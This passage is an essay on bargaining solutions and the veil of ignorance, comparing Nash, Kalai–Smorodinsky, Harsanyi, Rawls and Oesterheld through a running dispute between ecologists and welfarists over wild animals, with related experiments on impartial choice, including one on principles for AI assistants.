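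Critics usually attack that last condition. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea are dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea would like all of it, while Abe will be full after two-thirds. Nash's rule gives them half each, as it would if Abe wanted the whole serving too, because the deals in which he eats more than two-thirds are irrelevant alternatives. Bea could complain that Abe gets 75% of what he wants, while she gets only 50%.

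Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule in 1975 that answers Bea's complaint. Each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain without making the other worse off than disagreement would. Bea gets 60% of the broccoli and Abe gets 40%, which is 60% of what he wants. In the running example, the welfarists could reach 44.7 at most and the ecologists 96, so the rule is

(welfarists' score − 20) / (44.7 − 20) = (ecologists' score − 80) / (96 − 80)

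At (33.5, 88.8), each side gets about 55% of its largest possible gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's other conditions but replaced independence with monotonicity, which Nash's rule sometimes violates. Monotonicity requires that if new options raise the best score available to one party at every score for the other, the first party doesn't end up worse off.

The equal-gain rule is simpler:

welfarists' score − 20 = ecologists' score − 80

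Under the rule of equal gains, each side gains 10.6 points, at (30.6, 90.6). This rule satisfies a stronger kind of monotonicity, since new options never leave either party worse off. But it is not scale invariant, so it makes sense only if one point for the welfarists is somehow the same amount of good as one point for the ecologists.

| Rule | Welfarists | Ecologists | Welfarists' share of the weight |
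|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 33.3 | 88.9 | 40% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 33.5 | 88.8 | 40% |
| Equal gain | 30.6 | 90.6 | 38% |
| Largest unweighted sum | 50 | 75 | 50% |
| Largest sum, weighted by chance of winning | 12.5 | 98.4 | 20% |

The three bargaining rules give the welfarists results within three points of each other, in a range of acceptable deals almost 25 points wide. Changing the odds matters far more. If the sides were evenly matched, Nash's rule would give the welfarists about 61 points. The broccoli example shows that the choice of rule can matter more on a frontier with a sharp corner, but on a smooth curve like Tomasik's, the parties should probably worry less about the rule than about the disagreement point.

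### Weighting by power or by head count

The unweighted sum is largest at (50, 75), where the total is 125 points. The ecologists would refuse this deal, because fighting is worth 80 to them.

Weighting each side by its power, measured by its chance of winning a fight, does not fix this. The welfarists would then get 20% of the weight, and the weighted sum would be largest when they score 12.5, so now they would rather fight. Both sides accept the result only if the welfarists have between about 29% and 47% of the weight. The welfarists can get around 40% from a bargain, although they would win only one fight in five, because the ecologists lose so little by giving them their first points. Power determines what each side could get without a deal, but the final division also depends on what each side can offer the other at little loss to itself. Tomasik makes a similar point with an example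 in which staples can hold paperclips. The staple maker could offer to fill its staples with paperclips in exchange for more than a third of the metal, although it was no more likely to win a fight.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed weighting by power in his essay *Gains from trade: Slug versus Galaxy*. He imagines a galactic republic meeting a slug that possibly owns one leaf. If they simply put their utilities on the same scale and added them up, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production would go to pleasing the slug. The republic would never agree to this, and it's hard to see why it should, since it already represents the preferences of countless individuals.

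Armstrong suggests setting each party's utility to 0 for what it gets without a deal and to 1 for what it would get with complete control of the other's decisions. The republic stands to gain a leaf and the slug a galaxy, so making both gains equal to 1 magnifies the republic's preferences and shrinks the slug's. The sum of utilities then reflects the republic's preferences almost entirely. In the running example, complete control would be worth 80 extra points to the welfarists and 20 to the ecologists, so the ecologists' points count four times as much, which again leads to (12.5, 98.4).

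Armstrong accepts that one side can lose from a deal under his rule. He argues that agents who know nothing about their future trading partners should expect to gain more when the rule favours them than they lose when it doesn't. The commenters on his essay objected that most agents have a rough idea of how strong they are. Wei Dai pointed out that if Alice and Carol both value resources in proportion to the quantity, and Alice owns slightly more, Alice gets everything. Another commenter added that Alice would then have a reason to turn down a gift that made both of them richer but put Carol ahead.

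The alternative is to choose the compromise with the largest sum, counting everyone equally. If a third of the people are welfarists, that compromise is (25, 93.75), which both sides prefer to fighting. If two-thirds are welfarists, it is (100, 0), and the ecologists lose everything. So this method protects a large, weak group, but it doesn't protect a minority whose views can be accommodated only if others give up a lot.

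Räikkä's account of fairness helps explain why people argue past each other on this question. A compromise can be unfair because one party had the stronger position, because one side deceived the other while negotiating, because the result is unjust, or because one side conceded more than the other. The same compromise can be fair in some of these respects and unfair in others, and Räikkä thinks that even an unfair compromise binds the parties if they accepted it freely. Weighting by power plausibly predicts what strong and weak parties will agree to, but it is much harder to defend as an account of what they deserve. An arbitrator who could enforce a settlement would need some other reason to use it.

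### Utilities have no common scale

Both the unweighted sum and the equal-gain rule compare the welfarists' points with the ecologists', although the two scales are arbitrary. If we double all the welfarists' numbers, so that total victory is worth 200 to them, the unweighted sum becomes largest at total victory for the welfarists. The equal-gain rule instead gives them less, 26.5 of the old points rather than 30.6, because each of their gains now counts double and they need less to match the ecologists. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still choose the same compromises as before, which is a large part of their appeal.

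Nalebuff met the same puzzle when his company negotiated with a firm 2,000 times its size. A deal would save $5 million because the larger firm could buy ingredients more cheaply. The larger firm pointed out that $1 million would be life-changing for the smaller one but barely noticeable to itself, so it needed 80% of the savings for both to gain equally. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger firm, it could easily give up 80%. Both arguments rest on the same comparison of utilities, but the first equalises gains and the second equalises sacrifices. Laboratory results don't consistently favour either. Nalebuff cites a 1974 experiment in which people dividing tokens of unequal value came closer to equal sacrifices, and one from 1979 in which eight of nine reported results were at or near equal gains.

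A common remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. This assumes that total victory matters equally to everyone, so a fanatic and a person with a mild preference get the same weight. The result also depends on which outcomes are included. If the welfarists discovered a world that they valued twice as much as their old total victory, and that the ecologists considered worthless, all the welfarists' old scores would halve. The compromise with the highest unweighted sum would then move from (50, 75) to about (25, 94) in the old points, even though the new world would not be the one chosen.

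We could instead measure each party's range from the disagreement point to the best deal it could get. If we maximize the sum of Abe's and Bea's utilities on this scale, Abe gets all the broccoli he wants and Bea gets the remaining third, because each mouthful is a larger fraction of Abe's maximum gain than of hers. In another of Wei Dai's examples, Alice and Bob each own one unit of some resource. Alice would value a second unit as much as her first, while Bob hardly wants any more, and the most he could gain is a tenth of what Alice could. Armstrong's scale makes these two gains equal, and Bob ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units. Any scale must treat some pair of gains as equal, and when the parties' situations are very different, none of the simple scales looks right in every case.

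### Where is the disagreement point?

The disagreement point is obvious in a simple trade, where both people keep what they brought if they don't agree, but it often isn't in a conflict of values. If the ecologists and welfarists fail to agree, they might fight, carry on as they are, or each do as they please with whatever they already control. The choice of disagreement point makes a large difference. If it is a fight at odds of 20 to 80, Nash's rule gives (33.3, 88.9). If it is ruin for both sides, at (0, 0), the rule gives (57.7, 66.7), and the ecologists gain nothing from being stronger. A party can also try to move the point by making threats because, as Diffractor explains in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the point depends on what each side plans to do if the talks fail.

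Armstrong assumes that there is a definite default and sets aside the question of how to establish it. He thinks the default distinguishes an offer from a threat, because an offer proposes something better than the default and a threat something worse. He also wonders whether bargainers could do without a default, perhaps by setting one party's zero at what would happen to it if the other's decisions were made by an agent with exactly opposite aims, or by an agent picked at random. These suggestions would usually produce different zeros, and so different compromises. The difficulty is worse for a process meant to combine everyone's values, because many of the people it covers were never in a position to fight or to walk away.

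Agreeing on a disagreement point doesn't protect honest bargainers from liars. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, shows that under the Nash rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and his own, a party that knows everyone's preferences can get any outcome the rule would allow. It only has to claim that every other outcome is worse for it than no deal. For example, the welfarists could say that they would rather fight than accept fewer than 44 points, which would leave the ecologists with at most 80.6. If both sides lie this way, they will probably reach no deal. Armstrong leaves open how much damage a liar could do with less knowledge of the other side's preferences.

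### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. But real opponents usually disagree about facts as well as values, and Critch and Russell show that fixed weights are then inefficient.

In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, which a robot will divide for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If they instead program it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

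Once a robot with fixed weights sees the cake, it won't carry out this bet, because the colour doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys eating it. With equal weights, half each is worth 40 in total and a whole cake for one person is worth 30, so the robot always cuts the cake in half. If Alice has more than two-thirds of the weight, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

For an efficient result, the robot must adjust the weights as it learns:

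new weight = old weight × the probability that this person gave to what the robot observed

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and cutting it in half scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so the robot gives Alice all of it. Weaker disagreements shift the weights more slowly. If Alice gave an event a 60% chance and Bob gave it 40%, equal weights would become 60 to 40 when it happened, and about 69 to 31 after a second event of the same kind. The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes's rule for updating beliefs, but the weights measure the priority of each person's wishes. The robot must also use each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that person.

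*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of this work, gives the examples of two nations that could build a powerful AI system together and a couple buying a household robot. If sharing a machine looks like a bad deal to either party, each may get its own, which for nations could mean an arms race. Letting the parties bet on their beliefs makes sharing more attractive to both.

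However, Alice and Bob can both expect 27 points from the bet only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about the cake. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces 30 points in total, while cutting the cake in half produces 40. A bystander who thought the colours equally likely would expect the bet to give each of them 15. Critch and Russell assume that the two already know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own any further. Under that assumption, an agent that serves them on their own terms should accept the bet, but an impartial process meant to benefit them has a decent reason to refuse it. The loser may also refuse to honour the bet, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that their result helps only if the parties will still uphold the deal after the bets are settled.

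### Offering sets of options

Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose a common scale and a procedure for reaching a compromise without an arbitrator who knows what the parties want. An option's score for a party is the fraction of all possible options that the party considers no better than it, so an option at least as good as 90% of them scores 0.9. The compromise is the option that makes the lower of the two parties' scores as high as possible.

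Their story is about Caesar and Bibulus, the quarrelling Roman consuls of 59 BC, who have to set a tax rate between 0% and 100%. Caesar wants the lowest rate possible, and Bibulus wants a rate as close as possible to 50%. The compromise is a rate of one-third, which each consul considers at least as good as two-thirds of the options. For Caesar, these are the rates from one-third to 100%, and for Bibulus, they are the rates up to one-third and from two-thirds upwards.

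In the procedure, which they call the multimatum, Caesar offers Bibulus a set of rates. Bibulus can choose one of them, which ends the matter, or reject the set and offer Caesar another that is at least as large. Caesar must then choose from Bibulus's set.

Suppose Caesar offers all the rates from 0 to one-third and from just above two-thirds upward. Bibulus likes one-third best of these. If he rejects the offer, his own set must cover about two-thirds of the scale, and any set of that size includes a rate of roughly one-third or lower, which Caesar would choose. Bibulus can't do better by refusing, so he accepts one-third.

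If Caesar greedily offers only the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the scale, hoping that Bibulus will settle for 25%, Bibulus can reply with every rate from 50% upwards. That set is just as large, and Caesar's best choice from it is 50%, exactly what Bibulus wanted. A small offer lets the other side be selfish in return. Echenique and Núñez prove that, under fairly mild conditions on their preferences, two parties who look ahead like this always end up at the compromise. The arbitrator only has to measure the sets, but the consuls need to know each other's preferences well enough to predict the replies.

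The procedure's weak point is that its result depends on how we measure the size of a set. Echenique and Núñez prove that a suitable measure can make the compromise almost any efficient option that isn't either party's favourite. If the options are the points on Tomasik's frontier, counting them evenly along the welfarists' scale gives a compromise of (50, 75), while counting them evenly along the ecologists' scale gives about (71, 50). So we no longer need a common scale, but we have to decide how to count options. The procedure also has no disagreement point, so the ecologists, who expect 80 from fighting, would refuse to take part in either case. Echenique and Núñez suggest that later work could add an outside option. For now, the multimatum seems best suited to parties who have to share a decision and can't walk away, like the two consuls.

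### Three or more parties

A compromise among more than two parties can fail even if each of them prefers it to fighting alone, because some of them may do better by making a separate deal that excludes the others. Suppose three equally strong factions are dividing 100 points, and any two of them can defeat the third and take everything. If they agree on a third each, two of them can leave and take 50 each. The excluded faction can then offer one of those two 60 points to switch sides. Every division leaves some pair with less than it could take for itself, so no division is stable.

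Stability can also require a very uneven division. Suppose one strong faction needs just one partner to win, and two weak factions can't win without it. The weak factions will undercut each other until the strong one gets all 100 points. The Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join, would give the strong faction about 67 points and the weak ones about 17 each. Many people would find this fairer, but it isn't stable, because the strong faction and either weak one could get more by leaving out the other weak one.

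These calculations assume that the parties can transfer points to each other without loss, as they could with money. They can't do this when the frontier is curved. Tomasik lists three rival rules for that case, from Harsanyi in 1963, Lloyd Shapley in 1969, and Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen in 1992. The rules have different axioms and can lead to different divisions of the same gains. He doesn't know which one future factions would use, and thinks one may come to look like the obvious choice.

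## Does not knowing which side you are on give a reason to compromise?

Rules for dividing the gain from a compromise assume that the parties know which side they are on. Ignorance can help them settle in two different ways. The ecologists and the welfarists may know what they want but not which side will win, so each may prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble. Or we can imagine someone choosing an arrangement before finding out whether they will be an ecologist or a welfarist, a device philosophers call a veil of ignorance. A person can accept either argument and reject the other, and the two often lead to different compromises.

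### Not knowing who will win

When the parties know their values but not who will win, the reason to compromise is that both can gain by settling instead of gambling. As long as the frontier bulges outward and the two sides agree on the odds, some deals made in advance are worth more to each side than its chance of total victory.

Tomasik relies on this argument throughout, although he doesn't call it a veil. The argument doesn't require fairness or sympathy. He stresses that compromise is worth having even for someone who doesn't care at all about the other faction's goals.

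This reason to compromise does require ignorance, and both sides can lose by learning too much before they settle. Suppose they are evenly matched today, but a reliable forecast tomorrow will give one of them an 80% chance of winning. If they bargain today by Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains, the welfarists get about 61 points and the ecologists about 63. If they wait and the ecologists become the favourites, the same rule gives the welfarists 33.3 and the ecologists 88.9. If the welfarists become the favourites, they get 84.8 and the ecologists 28.1. On average, waiting gives the welfarists 59.1 and the ecologists 58.5. If the forecast were certain to be right, they would have nothing left to bargain over once it arrived, and each would average only 50.

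The two sides also have to be roughly realistic about their chances of winning. Tomasik suggests that animals may fight because each side has a different estimate of who would win. If the ecologists and the welfarists each think they have a 70% chance, the welfarists will demand at least 70 points. That leaves the ecologists with at most 51, but they expect 70 from a fight. On Tomasik's frontier, no deal can satisfy both sides once each puts its own chances above about 62%.

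After a fight, the winner no longer has this reason to compromise. Whether it will keep any earlier promise to share is a separate question.

### Not knowing which values you will have

The economist John Harsanyi proposed the first precise model of the veil of ignorance in 1953. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer describe it in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice* (2004). An impartial observer chooses how to divide a fixed amount of wealth among n people, and will then become one of them, with an equal chance of becoming each.

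The observer has to rank prospects such as being Alan with $1,000 and being Barbara with $3,000. Any division of the wealth is a lottery over such prospects, each with a probability of 1/n. If U(Alan, $1,000) is the observer's utility for being Alan with $1,000, and so on, the value of a division is

(1/n) × U(person 1, their wealth) + … + (1/n) × U(person n, their wealth)

Harsanyi adds that the observer must accept each person's preferences when imagining being that person. If Alan would turn down a gamble with his money, the observer must also turn it down when imagining being Alan. The observer's utility for being Alan is therefore Alan's utility, apart from a choice of scale, and the best division is the one with the largest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem gives the same kind of sum without an imagined observer. The veil adds a reason to make the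 weights equal, because the observer is equally likely to be anyone.

None of these steps depends on wealth, so we can replace the division of wealth with an arrangement for the world's wild places, and Alan and Barbara with a welfarist and an ecologist.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, built *A Theory of Justice* (1971) around a similar device, the original position. The people in it choose principles for their society without knowing their class, talents or place in that society. Davies explains in *John Rawls and the Veil of Ignorance* that they also don't know their conception of the good, which includes their values, their preferences about how their own lives should go, and their specific moral and political beliefs. They therefore don't know whether they are ecologists or welfarists.

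Rawls rejected ordinary bargaining because the result depends on what the bargainers start with. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, quotes his verdict: "To each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice." Rawls thought people don't deserve the class or talents they were born with, so these shouldn't affect the terms on which they live together. But once nobody knows anything that sets them apart, they all have the same interests and find the same arguments convincing, so one person picked at random could choose for everybody. Kis points out that this leaves no room for bargaining, so the choosers reach a consensus instead of a compromise. The terms they agree on may still be a compromise between the values that people turn out to have.

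### Why Harsanyi and Rawls reach different rules

Harsanyi's observer maximises the average of everyone's utilities. Rawls argued that people in the original position would guarantee equal basic liberties and accept inequalities only if they make the worst off as well off as possible. The second requirement, which he called the difference principle, follows the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst result is best.

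Harsanyi and Rawls disagree partly because their choosers know different things about their chances. Kurtulmus explains in *Uncertainty behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Harsanyi's observer faces a decision under risk, with a known and equal chance of being each person, and the usual approach to such decisions is to maximise expected utility. Rawls's choosers don't know how likely they are to end up in any position, so they face a decision under uncertainty, for which maximin is one of several plausible rules.

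Harsanyi's observer measures each person's utility by that person's own values, whereas Rawls's choosers count primary goods, such as liberties, income and wealth. Rawls thought people would want more of these goods no matter what their values were.

The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that Rawls had no good reason to hide people's chances of being each person. Anyone who knows they have an equal chance of being each person is already unable to favour themselves, so hiding the odds adds nothing to impartiality. Kurtulmus replies that even people who know they have an equal chance may face more than ordinary risk. He argues that, for some outcomes, no possible gain justifies any chance of something worse. Someone with a secure and decent life might refuse to take even a tiny risk of slavery for a chance of riches. If the words people use to compare lives are too vague to say exactly where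 such limits lie, people can't simply calculate an average. But people accept small risks of death for small gains whenever they drive to a shop, so it isn't obvious that many limits are this strict. Kurtulmus also doesn't claim to have shown that maximin is the correct rule.

### The ecologists and the welfarists behind the veil

Suppose the chooser has an even chance of being a welfarist or an ecologist and wants the highest average score. If the welfarists get W points on Tomasik's frontier, the average is

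½ × W + ½ × (100 − W²/100)

This average is half the unweighted sum of the two scores, so the best choice is again (50, 75), which averages 62.5. Tossing a coin to decide which side wins everything averages only 50, and so does giving everything to one side outright. The chooser therefore has a reason to compromise.

But if the two sides would be equally matched in a fight, the ecologists get the whole gain from this compromise. The chooser doesn't mind, because a point counts the same whoever gets it.

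For any other chance q of being a welfarist, the average is highest at W = 50q / (1 − q), capped at 100. The table compares the result with that of a fight in which each side's chance of winning equals the chooser's chance of being on that side.

| Chance of being a welfarist | Best average (welfarists, ecologists) | Fighting (welfarists, ecologists) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | (12.5, 98.4) | (20, 80) |
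| 40% | (33.3, 88.9) | (40, 60) |
| 50% | (50, 75) | (50, 50) |
| 60% | (75, 43.8) | (60, 40) |
| 67% | (100, 0) | (67, 33) |

A chooser with a 20% chance of being a welfarist leaves the welfarists worse off than a fight would. The average score is 81.25, barely above the 80 expected from giving the ecologists everything. At these matching odds, the chance of being a welfarist must be between 50% and about 61% for both sides to do at least as well as they would by fighting.

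Harsanyi's observer is equally likely to be each person, so the observer's chance of being a welfarist depends on how many welfarists there are. That chance can differ from the welfarists' chance of winning a fight, which depends on power.

A chooser who applied maximin to these scores would pick the point where both sides get about 62, however many people were on each side. Rawls would not have used these scores to compare the sides, because he thought choosers should count primary goods.

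The case for compromise also depends on the frontier. If it is a straight line, every division of the world averages 50 at even odds, so the chooser has no reason to prefer one division over another. If each side's value rises with the square of its resources, an even split averages 25 and giving everything to one side averages 50. Someone who wants the highest average would then choose imposition and not care who wins, although someone following maximin would still split the world. Not knowing your values gives you a reason to take both sides into account, but on some frontiers that isn't a reason to compromise.

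### Why would a real welfarist feel bound?

A welfarist who knows they are one might ask why they should care what they would have chosen if they hadn't known. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this objection on Econlib in 2014. He accepts that people should keep agreements they actually made, but he sees no reason to keep one they would have made only if they had been ignorant of obvious facts about themselves.

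Kis replies on Rawls's behalf that the imagined agreement is a test for people who already want to live with others on fair terms and need to work out what those terms are. It doesn't create an obligation, as a contract would. Real people know their situation and could exploit it, as Rawls acknowledged, so his principles can guide only those willing to accept moral limits on their self-interest.

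This reply seems right, but it means the argument can persuade fewer people. Welfarists who want to treat the ecologists fairly can use the veil to find out how, but those who think ending wild animals' suffering matters more have no reason to go behind it. Caplan also asks how we decide which facts to hide. We have to hide the ones that shouldn't affect the result, but an egalitarian and a libertarian disagree about which those are. If we hide a person's moral convictions, we treat them somewhat like a rich person's wealth, as something that shouldn't affect the rules, and many people with strong convictions would dispute that.

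### Following the policy you would have committed to

Some decision theorists think that a self-interested agent can have a reason to act as if it were still ignorant. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains the idea with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A perfectly reliable predictor tosses a coin, it lands tails, and the predictor asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, you would have received $10,000, but only if the predictor had foreseen that you would have paid on tails.

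Paying now gets you nothing. But if you could have committed yourself before the toss, you should have committed to paying, because that policy is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

An agent that expects to face many situations like this would do well to commit to always following the policy it would have chosen before learning its particular circumstances. Oesterheld calls this feature of a decision theory updatelessness. The agent still responds to new information. For example, it throws away an apple that tastes foul, because that was the best policy all along. It differs from other agents only in unusual cases, such as when somebody has predicted its choice. Even in those cases, Oesterheld regards the justifications for updatelessness that don't rely on a past chance to commit as less well established.

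Updatelessness applies when the parties don't know who will win. A welfarist who would have promised beforehand to share the world has a reason to share it after winning, of the same kind as your reason for paying the $100.

Not knowing your values differs from counterfactual mugging, where you want money whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the policy serves a goal you have throughout. An agent that has always been a welfarist was never equally concerned for the ecologists. If it gives up points for the sake of the ecologist it might have been, it gets nothing it wants in exchange. Oesterheld claims only that updatelessness lends the original position "some additional appeal", because both involve deciding from a similar perspective.

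The argument is stronger for agents that really were uncertain about their future values. Someone who expects to change their mind after long reflection could sensibly commit beforehand to leaving room for several views. Parents writing a trust for children they don't yet have could do the same.

### Cooperating with distant agents who reason alike

Oesterheld's main argument supports something close to Harsanyi's rule even when everyone knows their own values. He starts from a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people each receive a letter inviting them to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other players $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. The players can't communicate, and each cares only about their own money.

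Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But each player gets only $5 if everyone defects, and 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone cooperates. If the players know that they all think about such problems in much the same way, a player who cooperates can expect most of the others to cooperate too, even though the choice doesn't cause theirs. Hofstadter called cooperation on this basis superrationality. A player named Dennis can't do better by deciding that everyone should cooperate except people called Dennis, because players who reason like him will make exceptions for themselves rather than for him.

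Oesterheld applies this to a universe so large that it probably contains many agents who think like us, want different things and are too far away ever to meet us. In his example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It could reduce suffering slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to it, or create a thriving society worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art may have made her world very interesting but left a lot of suffering in it. If they reason alike, each agent's choice to help the other's values is evidence that the other does the same.

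In a perfectly symmetrical case, suppose each agent can either gain b units by its own values or give c units to each of k other agents chosen at random. If they all help others, each can expect to receive k × c units. Helping others is therefore better whenever

k × c > b

Oesterheld concludes that each agent should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's utilities, because agents who favour their own values will miss opportunities to do slightly more good for each other.

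The argument needs several contestable premises. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, a player should defect in Hofstadter's game. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers agreed with that theory's answer to the best-known problem of this kind and about 20% gave the opposing answer. The agents also have to care about distant places and have some idea of what the others want. Where their situations differ, it is unclear how much each should do. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake and like the flavours to different degrees. They can all gain by sending each other cake, but there are countless ways to do this, and the fact that they think alike isn't enough to determine which they should choose.

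The argument probably gives the ecologists and the welfarists, who live on the same planet, little extra reason to compromise. Oesterheld himself thinks it has few implications for people on Earth, because we usually have much better evidence of how others will behave than our own choices provide. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, the idea isn't currently one of the Center's research priorities, although work on it has continued since 2017.

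### How can anyone score the outcomes?

A chooser without any values could not rank one world above another. Harsanyi's observer avoids this problem by adopting each person's values in turn. The observer scores the world on the welfarists' scale when taking a welfarist's place, and on the ecologists' scale when taking an ecologist's place.

This works for comparing two worlds from one person's point of view, but the observer also has to compare points of view. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer point out that Harsanyi gives the observer everyone's attitudes to risk and the amount of wealth, but nothing that shows whether Alan is better off with $1,000 than Barbara is with $3,000. The veil therefore doesn't put utilities on a common scale.

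The obvious fix is to assume that we can compare how well off people are. Even then, the veil may not help the worst off. Suppose every $1,000 adds two units of wellbeing to Alan's life but only one to Barbara's, because she has an illness that limits what she can do with money. An observer who wants the highest average wellbeing gives all the money to Alan, even though he would be better off than Barbara with equal shares. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer prove that the veil often gives priority to the better off. They conclude that people who think justice should favour the worst off need some principle besides impartiality, and they propose solidarity.

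Rawls avoids comparing utilities by counting primary goods, but Kis argues that these can stand in for everyone's values only if they serve different values equally well, and he thinks nothing can guarantee that. Income does much more for someone who wants to build a private wildlife park than for an ecologist who wants a smaller economy and fewer roads. Primary goods are even less help in deciding what should happen to predators, since the ecologists and the welfarists could have the same liberties and incomes whether or not there are wolves.

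### Whose attitude to risk?

More cautious observers choose differently behind the veil. With even odds of being on either side, an observer who cares only about the average picks (50, 75) on Tomasik's frontier, and one who follows maximin picks (62, 62). An observer who takes the square root of each score before averaging, which is a milder kind of caution, picks about (56, 69). These choices are fairly close together, but if only a fifth of people are welfarists, the first observer gives the welfarists 12.5 points while the maximin observer still gives them 62.

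Kariv and Zame (2008), in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, show that choices made behind a veil of ignorance may reveal nothing beyond a person's ordinary preferences. Harsanyi and Rawls both thought that preferences behind the veil had to meet standards of rationality that didn't apply to ordinary tastes. Kariv and Zame prove that these preferences follow completely from how a person chooses between gambles with their own money and how they divide money between themselves and others when they know who will get what.

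The proof converts each distribution of income into a sum of money for the chooser alone. Suppose someone thinks that $50,000 for themselves and $30,000 for another person is just as good as $55,000 for themselves and nothing for the other. We can then replace the distribution with $55,000. Once we do this for every position they might occupy, the choice behind the veil becomes a gamble over sums of their own money, and their attitude to risk determines what they choose. The proof excludes people so spiteful that they would rather nobody got anything than have some distribution, and people so altruistic that no sum for themselves could be as good as some distribution that helps others. It also assumes that improving each possible result of a gamble never makes the gamble worse.

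For a completely selfish person, then, choosing behind the veil is the same as choosing a gamble for themselves. Suppose each person in one society has an equal chance of earning $20,000 or $60,000, while everyone in another earns $35,000. A selfish person who doesn't mind risk will prefer the first society and a cautious one may prefer the second, but neither is being more moral than the other.

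Harsanyi could answer that the observer is supposed to adopt each person's own attitude to risk, so the observer's tastes shouldn't matter. This answer fails when people differ in how much risk they would take with their own wellbeing. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer prove that no observer can then accept everyone's preferences and also rank every position by how well off its occupant is. A consistent observer must depart from somebody's preferences or compare people in some other way.

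### Cruel values and the choice of the pool

The chooser might also turn out to hold values that most people consider cruel. Suppose 1,000 people would each gain one point by watching somebody suffer, and the victim would lose 100. An observer with an equal chance of being each of the 1,001 people would gain about 0.9 points on average by allowing it. A bargain weighted by power can also allow cruelty. Tomasik imagines Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Tomasik expects that a compromise with Joe would be more than 99% against slavery, but only because people who agree with Joe have very little power. Such people have sometimes had a lot of power.

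The veil usually does better than this, because the chooser might turn out to be a slave. Maximin also rules out the cruel spectacle, since the victim ends up worse off than anyone would without it. Harsanyi proposed excluding clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism and malice. That would protect the victim, but somebody would have to judge which values are acceptable before the veil could combine them. That judgment doesn't seem very troubling in an extreme case like sadism, but it might be for the ecologists, because some welfarists would describe a wish to preserve predators and parasites as a wish for animals to suffer.

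Somebody also has to decide whom the chooser might become. Don Geddis, a reader who replied to Caplan, asked whether the chooser could become a person in another country or time, a member of another species, or an artificial intelligence. He thought the answer would settle most of the interesting questions.

Suppose, for example, that wild animals prefer less suffering and that we give them the same scores as the welfarists. If the chooser might be a wild animal, the chance of being on the welfarists' side is well over two-thirds, and total victory for the welfarists gives the best average score. If the chooser can only be a person who holds one of the two ideologies, the animals depend on the welfarists, as they would in a bargain. The choice itself may also affect who the chooser could be. Eliminating a habitat prevents many animals from ever existing, and it isn't clear whether the chooser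 could turn out to be one of them.

A defender of the veil can rightly reply that every impartial method has to decide who counts. Stating that decision clearly at least lets people argue about it, but the decision has to come from outside the veil. Oesterheld's argument for cooperating with distant agents does specify who counts, since it gives us a reason to help only those who reason as we do. This leaves out wolves and insects unless some of those reasoners care about them.

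### What people choose when their position is hidden

Experiments suggest that thinking behind a veil of ignorance makes people more impartial. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants and preregistered their plans for four of them. Participants first considered what they would want in a specific dilemma if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. They then responded to an ordinary version of the same dilemma.

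These participants later made more utilitarian choices, favouring the greatest overall benefit. The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a decision about policy for self-driving cars, and a choice between giving real money to a more effective or a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues found that the effect depended on impartial thinking, not just on sticking to a first answer, reasoning about probabilities or taking someone else's perspective in general.

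Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, report five studies with 2,508 participants. The participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of their group. Some knew whether they would be better or worse placed than the others, and some didn't. Those who didn't know were more likely to choose a principle that gave priority to the worst off. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices, and were more likely to stand by them later, when they knew their position and could gain by switching.

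Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the choices in these studies, which counts against the idea that people behind a veil are merely being cautious. This is compatible with Kariv and Zame's theorem, which also gives a role to how people treat others. The experiments don't establish which rule people prefer behind a veil, since one set found a shift towards the greatest overall benefit and the other a shift towards the worst off. The two sets used different tasks, and either kind of choice can be impartial.

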